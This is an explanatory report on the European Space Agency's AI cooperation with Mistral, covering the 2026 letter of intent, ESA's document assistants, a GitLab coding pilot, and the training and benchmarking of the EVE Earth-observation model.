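# The European Space Agency's cooperation with Mistral on artificial intelligence

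## The agreement in brief, and the two organisations behind it

On 16 September 2026, in Paris, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French artificial intelligence company Mistral signed a letter of intent to deepen their cooperation on AI. The signatories were Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive. ESA (2026) announced the letter on 23 September. A letter of intent states that the parties mean to cooperate, and it usually precedes any contract for work or money. This one sets up a framework for exploring how ESA might use Mistral's models and computing infrastructure. It builds on their earlier work together on Orbit, an AI assistant for ESA's engineers, and EVE (Earth Virtual Expert), a model for questions about Earth observation, the measuring of land, sea, ice and air mainly from satellites.

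### The European Space Agency

ESA is an intergovernmental organisation that European governments created in 1975 to pool money and expertise for space programmes too large for any one of them. It has 23 member states, of which Slovenia is the newest.

ESA is separate from the European Union. Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom belong to ESA but not to the EU. Seven EU countries are not full members of ESA. Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia are associate members, and the other three have formal cooperation arrangements. Canada also takes part in some ESA programmes. The EU is a partner of ESA and a large source of its funds. They work together on Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, and Galileo, its satellite navigation system. ESA also develops weather satellites with Eumetsat, which is separate from the EU.

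At a press briefing in January 2026, Aschbacher put ESA's budget for the year at €8.26 billion (edited transcript in SpaceQ, 2026). Member states supply 64.2% of it and the EU 23.4%, or about €1.9 billion. Another 8% or so pays for programmes that ESA runs for outside partners, such as the Italian satellite constellation IRIDE. (Aschbacher also gave the member states' share as €5.56 billion, which is too much for 64.2% but correct if it includes the 3.1% that ESA books as other income.) The annual budget rests on a three-year commitment of €22.3 billion, which the member states made at a conference in Bremen in 2025. This was 31% more than in the previous round, or 17% more after inflation.

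About 85% of ESA's spending goes to industry, which explains much of the agency's interest in language models. Companies build most of the hardware, while ESA's engineers define what a spacecraft has to do, follow the work and check the result, mostly through documents. They write specifications, such as a temperature at which an instrument must still work. Contractors respond with design documents and, later, test reports. At set points in a project, reviewers read the documents and decide whether the work can proceed. Two such reviews came up at the January briefing. ESA had closed the system requirements review for Iris², a planned European constellation of communications satellites, and a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had just passed the preliminary design review for its part of EnVision, a mission to Venus.

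ESA has a lot of this documentation, and more is coming. It counted 46 launches of satellites and missions in 2025 and planned up to 65 for 2026, 48 of them Earth-observation satellites. Its science directorate alone had 15 missions in operation and 12 in preparation. An engineer checking whether an earlier mission had the same fault has to find the right page in the right report, which a colleague may have written ten years ago. Scientists also need manuals, papers and processing code to interpret the satellites' measurements.

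A language model could plausibly help at several of these points by finding a requirement, summarising a test report, drafting a review comment or writing a script to process satellite data. ESA lists similar aims: easier access to knowledge, less repetitive work, and support for technical decisions that people continue to make.

### The technical terms, with examples

A *large language model* (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes text or code. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, adds one of the more probable pieces to the end, and repeats the process. For example, after "The satellite reached its", the word "orbit" gets a high probability.

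The pieces are *tokens*, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. "Orbit" may be a single token, while a rarer word such as "magnetometer" may take three. Suppliers commonly charge by the token. Every model also has a limit on how many tokens it can take in at once, so nobody can paste a space agency's whole archive into a question.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Anyone can download the trained weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers. Mistral 7B, the company's first model, is an example, and with roughly seven billion parameters it is small enough to run on a good laptop. With a closed model, the supplier keeps the weights, and customers normally send their text to the supplier's machines.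 The developer of an open-weight model may still keep other details private. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that Mistral shares its weights and many of its findings but holds back some trade secrets.

Software runs *on-premises* when it runs on computers that the user's organisation controls rather than on an outside cloud. If ESA installed a model on servers in its own computing centre, an engineer could ask it about a confidential test report without the report leaving the building. Open weights make this easy to arrange, but a supplier can also license a closed model to run on a customer's own machines.

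*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen data, such as texts from one field. The abbreviation SAR, for example, often stands for search and rescue in ordinary writing, but in Earth observation it nearly always means synthetic aperture radar, a technique that images the ground through cloud. Fine-tuning on a few thousand Earth-observation papers changes the model's parameters slightly, so that it is more likely to interpret SAR as radar even when the prompt doesn't specify the meaning.

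Fine-tuning does not make a model reliable about facts. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose a model states without qualification that the satellite Sentinel-3C reached orbit in 2023. In January 2026, according to SpaceQ, ESA still listed that launch for the coming year. The error occurs because the model predicts likely text. A date was likely to come next and 2023 was plausible, but prediction alone does not include checking whether the sentence is true.

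The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and the model answers from the passages found. But a search for matching words can miss relevant passages. For example, an engineer might ask, "Have any of our batteries overheated in a vacuum test?" The answer might be in a passage that reads, "Cell temperature exceeded the limit in the chamber," which shares almost no words with the question.

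Embeddings avoid this problem. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, so a computer can find passages on similar subjects by comparing their numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the engineer's question has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the passage about cell temperature has (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and a passage about a catering contract has (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). A common measure of similarity multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the two lists' lengths multiplied together. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result near 1 means that the passages are close in meaning. The question scores 0.99 with the temperature passage and 0.30 with the catering passage.

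In a RAG system, someone splits the documents into passages, and a program computes and stores an embedding for each one. When a question arrives, the program computes an embedding for it too and picks out the passages that score highest. It gives those passages and the question to the language model, which writes an answer, preferably with references so that the engineer can look at the original. A new test report can be added the day it comes in, without retraining the model, which is an advantage over fine-tuning for an organisation whose documents keep changing.

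RAG makes hallucinations less likely but does not rule them out. The search may miss the relevant passage or return a version of the specification that ESA has since replaced. The model may also misreport a passage it is given. The quality of such a tool therefore depends as much on the search and the state of the archive as on whose language model it uses.

### Mistral

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had been a researcher at Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral says it released Mistral 7B on 27 September that year. The company had 15 employees when it worked with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023. VentureBeat reported that it had 1,000 by May 2026.

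Mistral gives away models and earns money mainly by running its models in the cloud and charging for their use, as Deutscher (2026) describes in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. It also sells tools, including Forge, which customers use to train their own models, and Studio, which they use to turn models into agents. Agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps, such as looking something up in a database and then acting on what they find. Vibe is a ready-made agent that writes code and prepares spreadsheets. Customers can run it on-premises, which helps in industries with strict rules about data. According to Fortune, business customers in March 2025 were paying for a platform that gave them both open and closed models.

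Mistral said in its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, that it had more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC, and operated in 20 countries. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) also describes a business in AI for industrial engineering, which is closer to ESA's own work and has Airbus as a partner.

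When Aschbacher and Mensch signed the letter, Mistral's newest general models were Medium 3.5 and Small 4, alongside specialised ones such as OCR 4, which turns scanned pages into text. Its present flagship, Large 4, came three weeks later, with a preview on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. The model handles images as well as text. It has one trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any given token, which reduces the computing needed. Mistral offers three settings for how long the model reasons before it answers, so users can save money on simple tasks. Nolan places Large 4 among the strongest open-weight models and behind the best closed American ones.

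Anyone may download Large 4, but running it takes a set of specialised servers. All trillion parameters have to be in memory, active or not, and at one byte each they fill about a terabyte. An organisation that wants a model on its own premises has to budget for the servers or use a smaller model.

On 8 September 2026, eight days before the signing, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, which Mistral calls the largest equity fundraising that any European technology company has completed. A year earlier, Mistral had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). It is still a small firm by American standards. Its rival Anthropic is valued at $965 billion, nearly 40 times as much (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion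 valuation in funding round*).

Revenue is harder to establish because Mistral's executives have used several measures, though their figures are broadly consistent. In February 2026 Mensch gave an annualised figure "north of $400m", up from $20 million a year earlier, according to Sharecast News (2026). Annualised figures scale up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. In April the company forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of 2026, equivalent to $960 million a year. In September its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that it was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year.

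In May, VentureBeat reported a fourth figure, a 2026 revenue target of €1 billion (about $1.17 billion), which is harder to reconcile with the others. If Mistral's annualised revenue rises from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, the company will take in less than $1 billion over the year. The target may have been an annualised rate for the end of the year, or it may have included income outside Mistral's recurring contracts. It is safer to say that Mistral's management forecast annualised revenue of about $1 billion by the end of 2026. At September's exchange rate that is about €860 million, roughly a tenth of ESA's budget for the year.

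## ESA's internal assistants: ASK ESA and Orbit

ESA's first document assistant to use a Mistral model was a prototype called ASK ESA. Charles-Antoine Poncet, who leads AI work in the agency's IT department, presented it at a Data Protection Day event on 28 January 2025. ESA built a search system over its own documents and used a model that Mistral had already released to write the answers. *ASK ESA* (Poncet, 2025) loosely describes the prototype as a large language model that ESA was developing.

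In the slides for the talk, ESA said its staff had complained that information was scattered across separate repositories and that finding anything useful took too long. If it did nothing, ESA expected employees to take their questions to outside chatbots, which could lead to leaks of confidential data. It also expected teams to quietly build their own assistants, so that the agency would pay for the same work several times.

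An engineer with a review the next morning could leak a 90-page test report by pasting it into a public chatbot for a summary. The text would then be on another company's servers, and the terms of service might let that company keep it or train a model on it. The report may not be ESA's to share, since contractors write many of these documents and compete with one another. The risk is plausible, but ESA gave no figure for how often this happened.

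### How the prototype answered a question

ESA's example question was "What are the optimal processing speeds for Ti6Al4V in SLM process?" Ti6Al4V is a titanium alloy with about 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium. SLM, or selective laser melting, is a kind of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal powder one thin layer at a time. The part ends up with pores if the laser moves too fast, because some of the powder doesn't melt, or too slowly, because the metal overheats.

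The system does most of its processing before a user asks a question. PyPDF extracts the text from PDF files, and the system cuts it into chunks of about 250 words, so a 100-page report might yield 200 chunks. A small model, miniLM-L6-v2, then converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system stores the embeddings in a database designed for them, and ESA named two such databases, ChromaDB and Weaviate.

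miniLM-L6-v2 also has to compute the embedding of the titanium question, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. LangChain, a software library that connects language models to other programs, then passes the question and the closest chunks to Mistral-7B-v0.1, which writes the answer.

In ESA's diagram, the model receives a "standalone question", one that makes sense without the earlier conversation. If the engineer follows up with "And for thinner layers?", a search for those words alone would find nothing useful, so the system first has to rewrite them as something like "What laser speeds suit Ti6Al4V when the layers are thinner?"

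The design is simple and cheap, but each step can fail in its own way. A report might give the processing speed in one chunk and the laser power and layer thickness in the chunk before. If the search returns only the chunk with the speed, the engineer gets a number without the machine settings it applies to. Processing speeds also tend to be in tables, which text extraction from PDFs often scrambles. ESA listed search in tables, graphs and images among the platform's features, but some of the listed features were still only planned.

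The most widely used version of miniLM-L6-v2 processes only the first 256 tokens of a text by default, and a 250-word chunk of technical English is usually longer than that. Unless the developers changed this setting, the last lines of many chunks did not affect the search.

ESA wanted the assistant to do more than look up values. The main uses it listed included explaining concepts and acronyms, listing relevant papers, writing syntheses, comparing two documents and checking for the latest updates. It also wanted the assistant to admit when it had no answer. The design suits some of these uses much better than others. Explaining an acronym takes one good chunk. Listing the relevant papers requires finding all of them, which a search that returns the five or ten closest chunks cannot guarantee. Comparing two versions of a specification is harder still, because the difference that matters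 may be a single number, and two chunks that differ by one number have nearly identical embeddings.

The models needed only modest hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes. ESA estimated that a small model would need one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and a large model three or four. A single department could plausibly pay for that, which helps explain why ESA had so many prototypes.

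### What the testers reported

ESA collected feedback from more than 20 testers across 18 prototypes. It reported that they found information ten times faster and saved 30 to 180 minutes, and that 50 people used the tool each day. Testers also said it sped up troubleshooting and reviews and helped newcomers settle in.

If a search becomes ten times faster and saves 30 minutes, it used to take about 33 minutes and now takes three. If it saves 180 minutes, it used to take 200. The testers were therefore probably thinking of long searches through several archives. ESA did not specify whether the time saved was per question, per day or over some other period, so nobody can convert it into working time across the agency.

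There are other reasons for caution. With twenty-odd testers for 18 prototypes, each prototype had little more than one tester on average, unless the same people tried several. People who agree to test a new tool tend to like new tools, and the team that built the system also collected the testers' opinions. The testers seem to have estimated their time savings, and people are poor at estimating how long a task would have taken without help.

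ESA also reported nothing about accuracy. If the assistant gives a wrong laser speed in three minutes, the engineer may lose far more than the half hour saved. A careful engineer will check the original report, which takes back some of the time saved. ESA could have given the same 50 questions to two groups of engineers, one with ASK ESA and one with the ordinary search tools, timed both groups and asked specialists to mark the answers. It does not appear to have published such a test. One tester said, "It helps to search in the right direction", which is probably the safest description of what the prototype could do.

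### ESA's comparison with Copilot

In the same talk ESA compared ASK ESA with Copilot Enterprise, Microsoft's AI assistant for organisations.

| | Copilot Enterprise | ASK ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Microsoft's cloud data | ESA's internal sources |
| Location | Microsoft's servers | ESA's premises |
| Privacy | Recently suspended at ESA over data privacy | Sensitive information stays inside ESA's network |
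| Transparency | Black box | Users see which documents influenced the answer |
| Customisation | Limited | Adjustable models, sources and interface |
| Cost | Subscription for each user | Installation and maintenance |
| Performance | Potentially faster | Optimised for specific tasks |

Privacy concerns had already led to the suspension of a commercial assistant at ESA, so the emphasis on keeping data in-house responded to an actual problem. ESA did not explain what the concerns were or how long the suspension would last.

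The rest is a comparison by people promoting ASK ESA, and it is too favourable to their product in places. ESA cited an internal study to claim that its own system gave better answers, but that study compared Copilot with a system called Cosmobot, and ESA's slides do not explain how Cosmobot relates to ASK ESA. The link to the study leads to Microsoft's SharePoint, so ESA had not moved all its documents off Microsoft's cloud. The comparison also overstates the difference in transparency. It is useful for engineers to be able to check an assistant's answers against the source documents it lists, but Copilot can cite documents too, and Mistral 7B's own workings are as opaque as those of any other language model.

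ESA promised a "low and predictable" cost but gave no figure. ASK ESA does have a cost advantage if many people use it, because a subscription charges the same amount for each additional user, while a server costs much the same for 50 users as for 500, until it becomes too slow.

Running the system on ESA's own computers keeps text away from outside companies but does not by itself restrict who can see it inside ESA. One benefit ESA advertised was a common store of embeddings, which would let departments learn from one another's documents. But if that store holds two rival companies' bids, an engineer who may read only one of them must not receive an answer based on the other. The system therefore has to check each user's permissions before it gives the model any chunks. ESA listed access control and control by the data's owners among the platform's features. It had also begun a security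 assessment, which had found no major threats by the time of the talk.

### DXC and the agency-wide platform

DXC Technology announced the contract for an agency-wide version on 13 February 2025 in *DXC Helps European Space Agency Launch GenAI Agents* (2025). DXC, an American IT services company, had worked with ESA for 15 years, and ESA's January slides already showed it as the project's service provider. The slides also described a plan to work in six-week cycles and let any AI specialist at ESA contribute to the code.

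Besides document search, the contract covered a platform that DXC was to develop using Nvidia hardware and Mistral's models. Any ESA department could build and run its own AI applications on it, including agents. This was a sensible response to the duplication ESA feared, because departments could have their own assistants while sharing servers, security checks and models.

Mistral's role is less clear. DXC presented Mistral as the source of the models but did not describe it as a party to the contract. Anyone may download Mistral 7B, so ESA could have used it without an agreement with the company. ESA's slides also listed the option of using other language models. ASK ESA is good evidence that ESA was content to build on Mistral's models, but weaker evidence that the two organisations were working closely together in early 2025.

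Jeribi (2025), a DXC vice president, writes in *How industries are putting private AI to work* that by September 2025 the Mistral model was running in ESA's own data centre and ESA could audit how the system reached its answers. The usage figures also come from DXC and are somewhat hard to interpret.

One slide in *Vesmírna AI (ESA)* (Možucha, 2025), a DXC talk at the Slovak technology conference ITAPA in December 2025, lists several figures under ESA's name, including more than 4,000 users, 11,000 "augmented staff" and average productivity gains of 30%. These figures all refer to ESA, but to different phases of its project. DXC Technology's *Enterprise Intelligence* divides the project into three phases and gives figures for two of them. The 4,000 users belong to the document-search service, while the 11,000 staff and the 30% belong to a later phase called "Enterprise ChatGPT", a private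 general-purpose chatbot.

ESA has far fewer than 11,000 employees. Its introductory page, which it has kept up to date, lists around 3,000 staff for 2025 (ESA, 2000). De Selding reports in *ESA staff rising by 13% in 2026* that the number will reach 3,400 in 2026 and that ESA also has several thousand contractors. Staff and contractors would total 11,000 only if there were about 8,000 contractors.

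ITAPA's summary of the talk casts further doubt on the 11,000 figure as a count of users. It lists the main target groups as more than 4,000 people using the system and 11,000 *other* employees, which would total over 15,000 people. Možucha's slide also describes the chatbot as "gradually rolling out", so in December 2025 it had not yet reached everyone. The 11,000 is most likely the number of people the project was meant to serve, perhaps including staff at outside suppliers, since DXC planned a portal open to them.

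The figure of 4,000 is more believable as a count of actual users. It too exceeds ESA's staff, so it must include contractors. DXC does not define "user", so the figure may include people who logged in only once, and it cannot be compared with the 50 users a day that ESA reported in January.

The 30% gain is the least reliable of the figures. ITAPA's summary attributes it to development, administration, decision-making and knowledge sharing, which have no obvious common measure of productivity. DXC Technology's *DXC Private AI* (2025), a catalogue entry for British public bodies from the same month, advertises a 30% gain "for selected job functions within an enterprise" and names no customer. If that is the ESA figure, it was never an average over 11,000 people. DXC does not explain in any of these sources how it measured the gain, or against what. It is reasonable to conclude that several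 thousand people had used ASK ESA by the end of 2025, but there is not yet good evidence of how much more work they got done.

### A coding assistant in ESA's GitLab

ESA's programmers got Mistral's models through a separate project. ESA runs its own installation of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and review one another's changes. GitLab sells an AI add-on, Duo, which can write and complete code and includes a chatbot, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GitLab Duo Enterprise*. For example, when a programmer types the name of a function that converts a satellite's radiance readings to temperatures, Duo might suggest the whole formula, which the programmer can accept or ignore.

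According to undated banners on ESA's GitLab site, ESA surveyed staff and contractors about AI coding to prepare for a full pilot, and later opened registration, admitting that it had "taken a bit of time". The pilot offered ESA's programmers code completion in their own editors and generative AI functions on the GitLab site. ESA advertised it as "powered by Mistral models", with a European flag.

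Another banner told users that Mistral Large 4, under the nickname "Le Chonk", now powered GitLab Duo. Mistral previewed that model on 6 October 2026, so ESA switched to it after the letter of intent and within two months of the preview. GitLab Duo has evidently kept much closer to Mistral's best models than ASK ESA, whose prototype used a model that was 16 months old at the time of Poncet's talk.

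ESA does not state in its banners where Large 4 runs. If it runs on ESA's own machines, it needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors, a much larger investment than the single A100 that a small model needed. If it runs on Mistral's cloud, ESA sends its code outside the agency, which may be acceptable for a script that plots public data but not for a spacecraft's flight software. ESA keeps its fuller account of the pilot on an internal page and has not published the number of participants or any results.

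Results should be easier to measure here than for ASK ESA. Programmers already run automatic tests on their code, and GitLab keeps a history of every change, so ESA could count how many suggestions pass review and how many cause faults later. The tests miss some errors, but an ASK ESA answer about titanium, for example, has no such tests.

### Orbit

ESA's September 2026 announcement of the letter names two existing projects, EVE and Orbit, but not ASK ESA or the GitLab pilot. EVE is the Earth-observation model, and Orbit is described as "a secure AI assistant supporting engineering activities". This description of Orbit appears to be all that ESA has published about it. ESA has not disclosed which Mistral model Orbit uses, which documents it can search (if any), who built it or how many engineers have access. "Secure" could mean that Orbit runs on ESA's premises, or on an outside cloud with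 encryption and contractual safeguards.

Orbit and ASK ESA both involve Mistral and have engineers among their users. Orbit could be a new name for ASK ESA, an application on DXC's platform or a separate project in which Mistral has a more direct role. ESA has not publicly connected the two, and it has developed other assistants for engineers, so the similarities do little to show how they are related. ASK ESA's user numbers and time savings cannot be assumed to apply to Orbit.

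ESA has published neither a list of tasks nor a level of maturity for Orbit, but it has published both for another of its assistants. *AI-powered Digital Assistant (AIDA)* describes a tool that works on systems engineering models, which are structured descriptions of a spacecraft's parts and functions. AIDA can propose how to break down a requirement for the whole spacecraft into requirements for its parts, suggest missing functions or components, and check whether the requirements and the design agree. ESA puts AIDA's maturity at about level 4 on a nine-level scale, roughly the stage at which a technology works in a laboratory.

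## How the Earth-observation model EVE was built and tested

ESA has published much more about EVE than about Orbit. The EVE chat service runs on the language model EVE-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2, which is an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. The paper *EVE* (Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the training step by step and gives scores for EVE-Instruct and several competitors, so outsiders can check much of the work.

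### Who did the work and who paid

Φ-lab, ESA's laboratory for new methods in Earth observation, funded EVE through FutureEO, one of the agency's Earth-observation programmes. The paper does not give the amount. Pi School, an Italian organisation that trains AI engineers and builds prototypes for clients, led the development. According to ESA Φ-lab's *Earth Virtual Expert (EVE)*, the translation company Translated founded Pi School in 2017. Translated also annotated data for the project. Imperative Space, which makes films and online courses about space, contributed subject expertise, and the publisher Wiley licensed some of its text.

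Two of the paper's nine authors work at Mistral. ESA Φ-lab's release page for *EVE* lists Mistral's infrastructure among the computers used to train the model, along with commercial clouds and MareNostrum, a publicly funded European supercomputer. It is unclear whether ESA paid Mistral for its share of the work.

EVE began without Mistral. Slides from before the pilot by Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, also titled *EVE*, gave May 2024 as the starting date and listed only Pi School, Imperative Space and Φ-lab as members of the consortium. The team had by then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta, and wanted a larger one with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They later chose Mistral Small 3.2, which is near the bottom of that range, but do not explain why. Help from Mistral's own engineers would have been a good reason.

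### Collecting the text

The team chose 172 sources from 22 publishers and institutions and collected 5.3 billion tokens of text. Of these, 4.2 billion came from open-access publications and 1.1 billion from Wiley under licence.

About 90% of the text the team has since released comes from three sources: the journal publisher MDPI (47%), the scientific publisher Copernicus (26%; not the EU programme of the same name), and the American biomedical archive NCBI (17%). NASA accounts for about 0.1%, and ESA isn't on the list. EVE-Instruct's specialist training therefore seems to have come mostly from journal articles, so there is little reason to expect the model to know ESA's internal engineering documents.

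Most scientific papers are PDF files, which are hard to convert to clean text. Atrio and colleagues tested eight conversion tools on 1,000 PDFs. To score each tool, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn its output into the correct text, divided that count by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. A tool that reads "orbit" as "0rbit" scores 0.8, because one of the five characters has to be changed.

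PyPDF2, from the same family of software as ASK ESA's PyPDF, had the best score on running text, 0.84, but scored zero on both formulas and tables. The team chose Nougat, which managed only 0.74 on running text but 0.55 on formulas and 0.41 on tables. Even Nougat's score on tables is poor, and some of its errors probably ended up in EVE's training text. (The "correct" text was itself a transcription by GPT-4, so the scores are approximate.)

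The team then removed duplicates, repaired broken formulas and replaced authors' names and email addresses with placeholders.

### Writing more text with other models

A language model may fail to reproduce a fact that appears only once in its training data, and does better when the fact appears in many different wordings. The team therefore used language models to rewrite the collected papers and write questions about them, which produced about 21 billion tokens of synthetic data.

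One method, Active Reading, starts with a passage that a model has rated "Best" for quality and relevance. In one version, a model writes roughly four questions that the passage answers and proposes two study strategies for each, such as comparing two radar wavelengths for measuring forests or planning which satellite to use after a flood. In another version, a model picks at most two strategies from a fixed list. A timeline is allowed only if the passage contains at least ten dates, and a glossary only if it defines at least six technical acronyms. Mistral Medium 3.1 selected the strategies, and Mistral Small 3.2 wrote the new text so that the style would be close to what the model being trained already produced.

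The team also turned documents into question-and-answer pairs. Some came with a source passage, some did not, and others required combining facts from several places. A few trained EVE-Instruct to identify itself and its developers. The team generated the pairs with several models, including Mistral Large 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Language models then checked the results for relevance and accuracy, and the team kept only some of them.

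The total of 21 billion tokens probably overstates how much new text the models wrote. The team released 10.7 billion tokens of this data, of which 21 million are questions and 60 million are answers. The other 10.6 billion, about 99%, are context passages that accompany the questions. If the unreleased data is similar, much of the 21 billion is existing text that the team attached to new questions, presumably often using the same passage several times.

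### Training the model

The final training mix had about 33.5 billion tokens. About 30% was long-form text, such as articles and rewritten passages, and 70% was instruction text, which pairs requests with good responses. The breakdown below is based on the percentages that Atrio and colleagues give for each part.

| Billions of tokens | Long-form | Instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General "replay" text | 5.0 | 14.1 | 19.1 |
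| Earth observation and Earth sciences | 5.0 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| Total | 10.0 | 23.5 | 33.5 |

More than half of the mix was therefore unrelated to the Earth. A model that trains only on a new subject tends to lose skills it had before, because the same parameters serve both. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is replay, which means mixing in general text so that training keeps correcting the model on its old skills. When the team used a larger share of Earth-observation text, the model did better on that subject but worse at other things, particularly using software tools and structured reasoning.

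Original scientific text made up only 1.6 billion tokens of the long-form part, though more of it appeared as context for the questions.

The team's original plan included continued pretraining, a simpler method in which the model goes on predicting the next token in raw text. Atrio and colleagues concluded that 5.3 billion tokens were too few for this to work alone. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and in early experiments a rate high enough for the model to pick up new facts also made it worse at following instructions. The team settled on a rate between those typical of continued pretraining and instruction tuning, and mixed long-form and instruction text in the same runs.

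The team also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million, LoRA might train two strips of 4,096 by 16 numbers, multiply them and add the product to the block. The strips hold about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the original. This method needs little computing power and disturbs the model little, but the model also tends to learn less from it. Another option was regularisation, which penalises changes to the parameters during training. The team reports that its own method balanced new knowledge and old skills better than either of these, but it gives no scores for the rejected versions, so readers cannot tell by how much.

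Since different mixes had different strengths, the team trained ten versions and averaged them, parameter by parameter. If a parameter was 0.20 in five versions and 0.30 in the other five, it became 0.25 in the merged model. Averaging can work here because all ten versions started from the same parent model and their parameters were still close to its values, whereas averaging ten unrelated models would produce nonsense.

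The last stage was preference training with Online Direct Preference Optimization, in which the model writes competing answers to a prompt and is trained to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The team used the recipe and preference data that Mistral had developed for its Ministral 3 models. The earlier slides included a plan for 5,000 preference examples about Earth observation, but the final stage mainly improved formatting and style.

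The authors estimate that generating the data, training and testing the model caused about 38 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent emissions.

### The test set

No standard test measured how well language models answer questions about Earth observation, so the team made one with 5,693 items. People and language models drafted the items, and 25 experts in Earth observation and the Earth sciences reviewed and corrected them.

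| Part of the test | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one right answer | 1,261 | What is the main obstacle to optical imaging after severe weather? (Cloud cover) |
| Multiple choice, any number of right answers | 431 | Which statements are true about surging glaciers? |
| Hallucination detection | 2,326 | Is there a false statement in this answer about radar? |
| Open questions | 1,257 | What is the calving front of an ice stream? |
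| Open questions with documents | 418 | How does LiDAR map buildings? (with three documents) |

The glacier question has four options, of which A and C are right. If a model picks A, C and D, its exact-match score is 0. Its overlap score is the number of options in both the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number in at least one of them. Here that is two (A and C) divided by three (A, C and D), or 0.67. If the model had picked only A, its overlap score would have been 0.5.

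The hallucination-detection test measures how well the model identifies answers that contain a false statement, such as the claim in the radar example that radars cannot work at night. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are false) and recall (the share of false answers that the model flags). It is twice their product divided by their sum. About half of the answers in this test are false, so a program that flags every answer has a precision of about 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67, which is a baseline for judging other scores on this test.

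Open questions are harder to mark, so the team used four language models as judges, which compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0 to 5 points. The published score is the average, converted to a 100-point scale. A partly correct answer gets 3 points, or 60 on that scale, so a score of 78 does not mean that 78% of the answers were right.

The judges also compared EVE-Instruct's answers directly with those of each competitor. These comparisons give a win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. If a judge prefers EVE-Instruct on 30 questions out of 100, prefers the other model on 26 and calls 44 ties, EVE-Instruct's win rate is (30 + 22) / 100, or 52%, and the other model's is 48%. The published rate is the average over the judges. EVE's scoring guide, *Earth Observation Evaluation Tasks*, describes a gap of less than five percentage points between the two models as negligible.

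### Results against similar models

Atrio and colleagues compared EVE-Instruct with its parent, Mistral Small 3.2, and with three other open-weight models that they consider similar in size.

| Score out of 100 | Mistral Small 3.2 | EVE-Instruct | Qwen3 30B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 83.5 | **96.4** | 93.0 | 87.3 | 91.7 |
| Several right answers, exact match | 70.3 | **77.7** | 66.4 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
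| Several right answers, overlap | 80.2 | **86.1** | 78.4 | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Hallucination detection, F1 | 82.2 | **84.7** | 81.3 | 75.1 | 66.1 |
| Open questions | 91.8 | **96.4** | 94.9 | 94.4 | 87.4 |
| Open questions with documents | 71.9 | 78.3 | **81.8** | 78.3 | 71.7 |

EVE-Instruct improved most over its parent, Mistral Small 3.2, on questions with one right answer, where it made 46 mistakes and the parent made 208. However, the parent's result looks oddly low, because the parent came last of the five models on this test but beat Qwen3 and Gemma on the harder questions with several right answers. Perhaps it lost points for format, for example by writing an explanation where the scoring program required a letter. The paper does not break down the errors. Qwen3 is a safer comparison, and EVE-Instruct got 42 more questions right than Qwen3, too many to explain by luck.

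The improvement on hallucination detection is much smaller, from 82.2 to 84.7. If the model's precision and recall are about equal, it misses about 15 of every 100 false answers and raises about as many false alarms. This is a considerable weakness because the chat service relies on EVE-Instruct to check its own answers. Llama 4 Scout scored slightly below the 67 that a program would get by flagging every answer.

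On questions with documents, EVE-Instruct scored 78.3, below Qwen3's 81.8 and level with Gemma. This test is the closest to how the EVE service works, since it normally searches a document collection before answering. Atrio and colleagues point out that judges still preferred EVE-Instruct's answers to Qwen3's in direct comparison, but the win rate was only 52.1%, a negligible lead by the project's own guide. They also point out that EVE-Instruct is the smaller model, which is misleading because Qwen3 needs less computing to write an answer. Qwen3 30B has more parameters but uses only three billion of them for each token, while EVE-Instruct uses all 24 billion.

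### Results against larger models

The team ran the same tests on six other models, most of them much larger. EVE-Instruct did well for its size. It had the best score on questions with one right answer, ahead of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which scored 95.2, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 94.4. By average rank across the six scores, it came third, behind those two.

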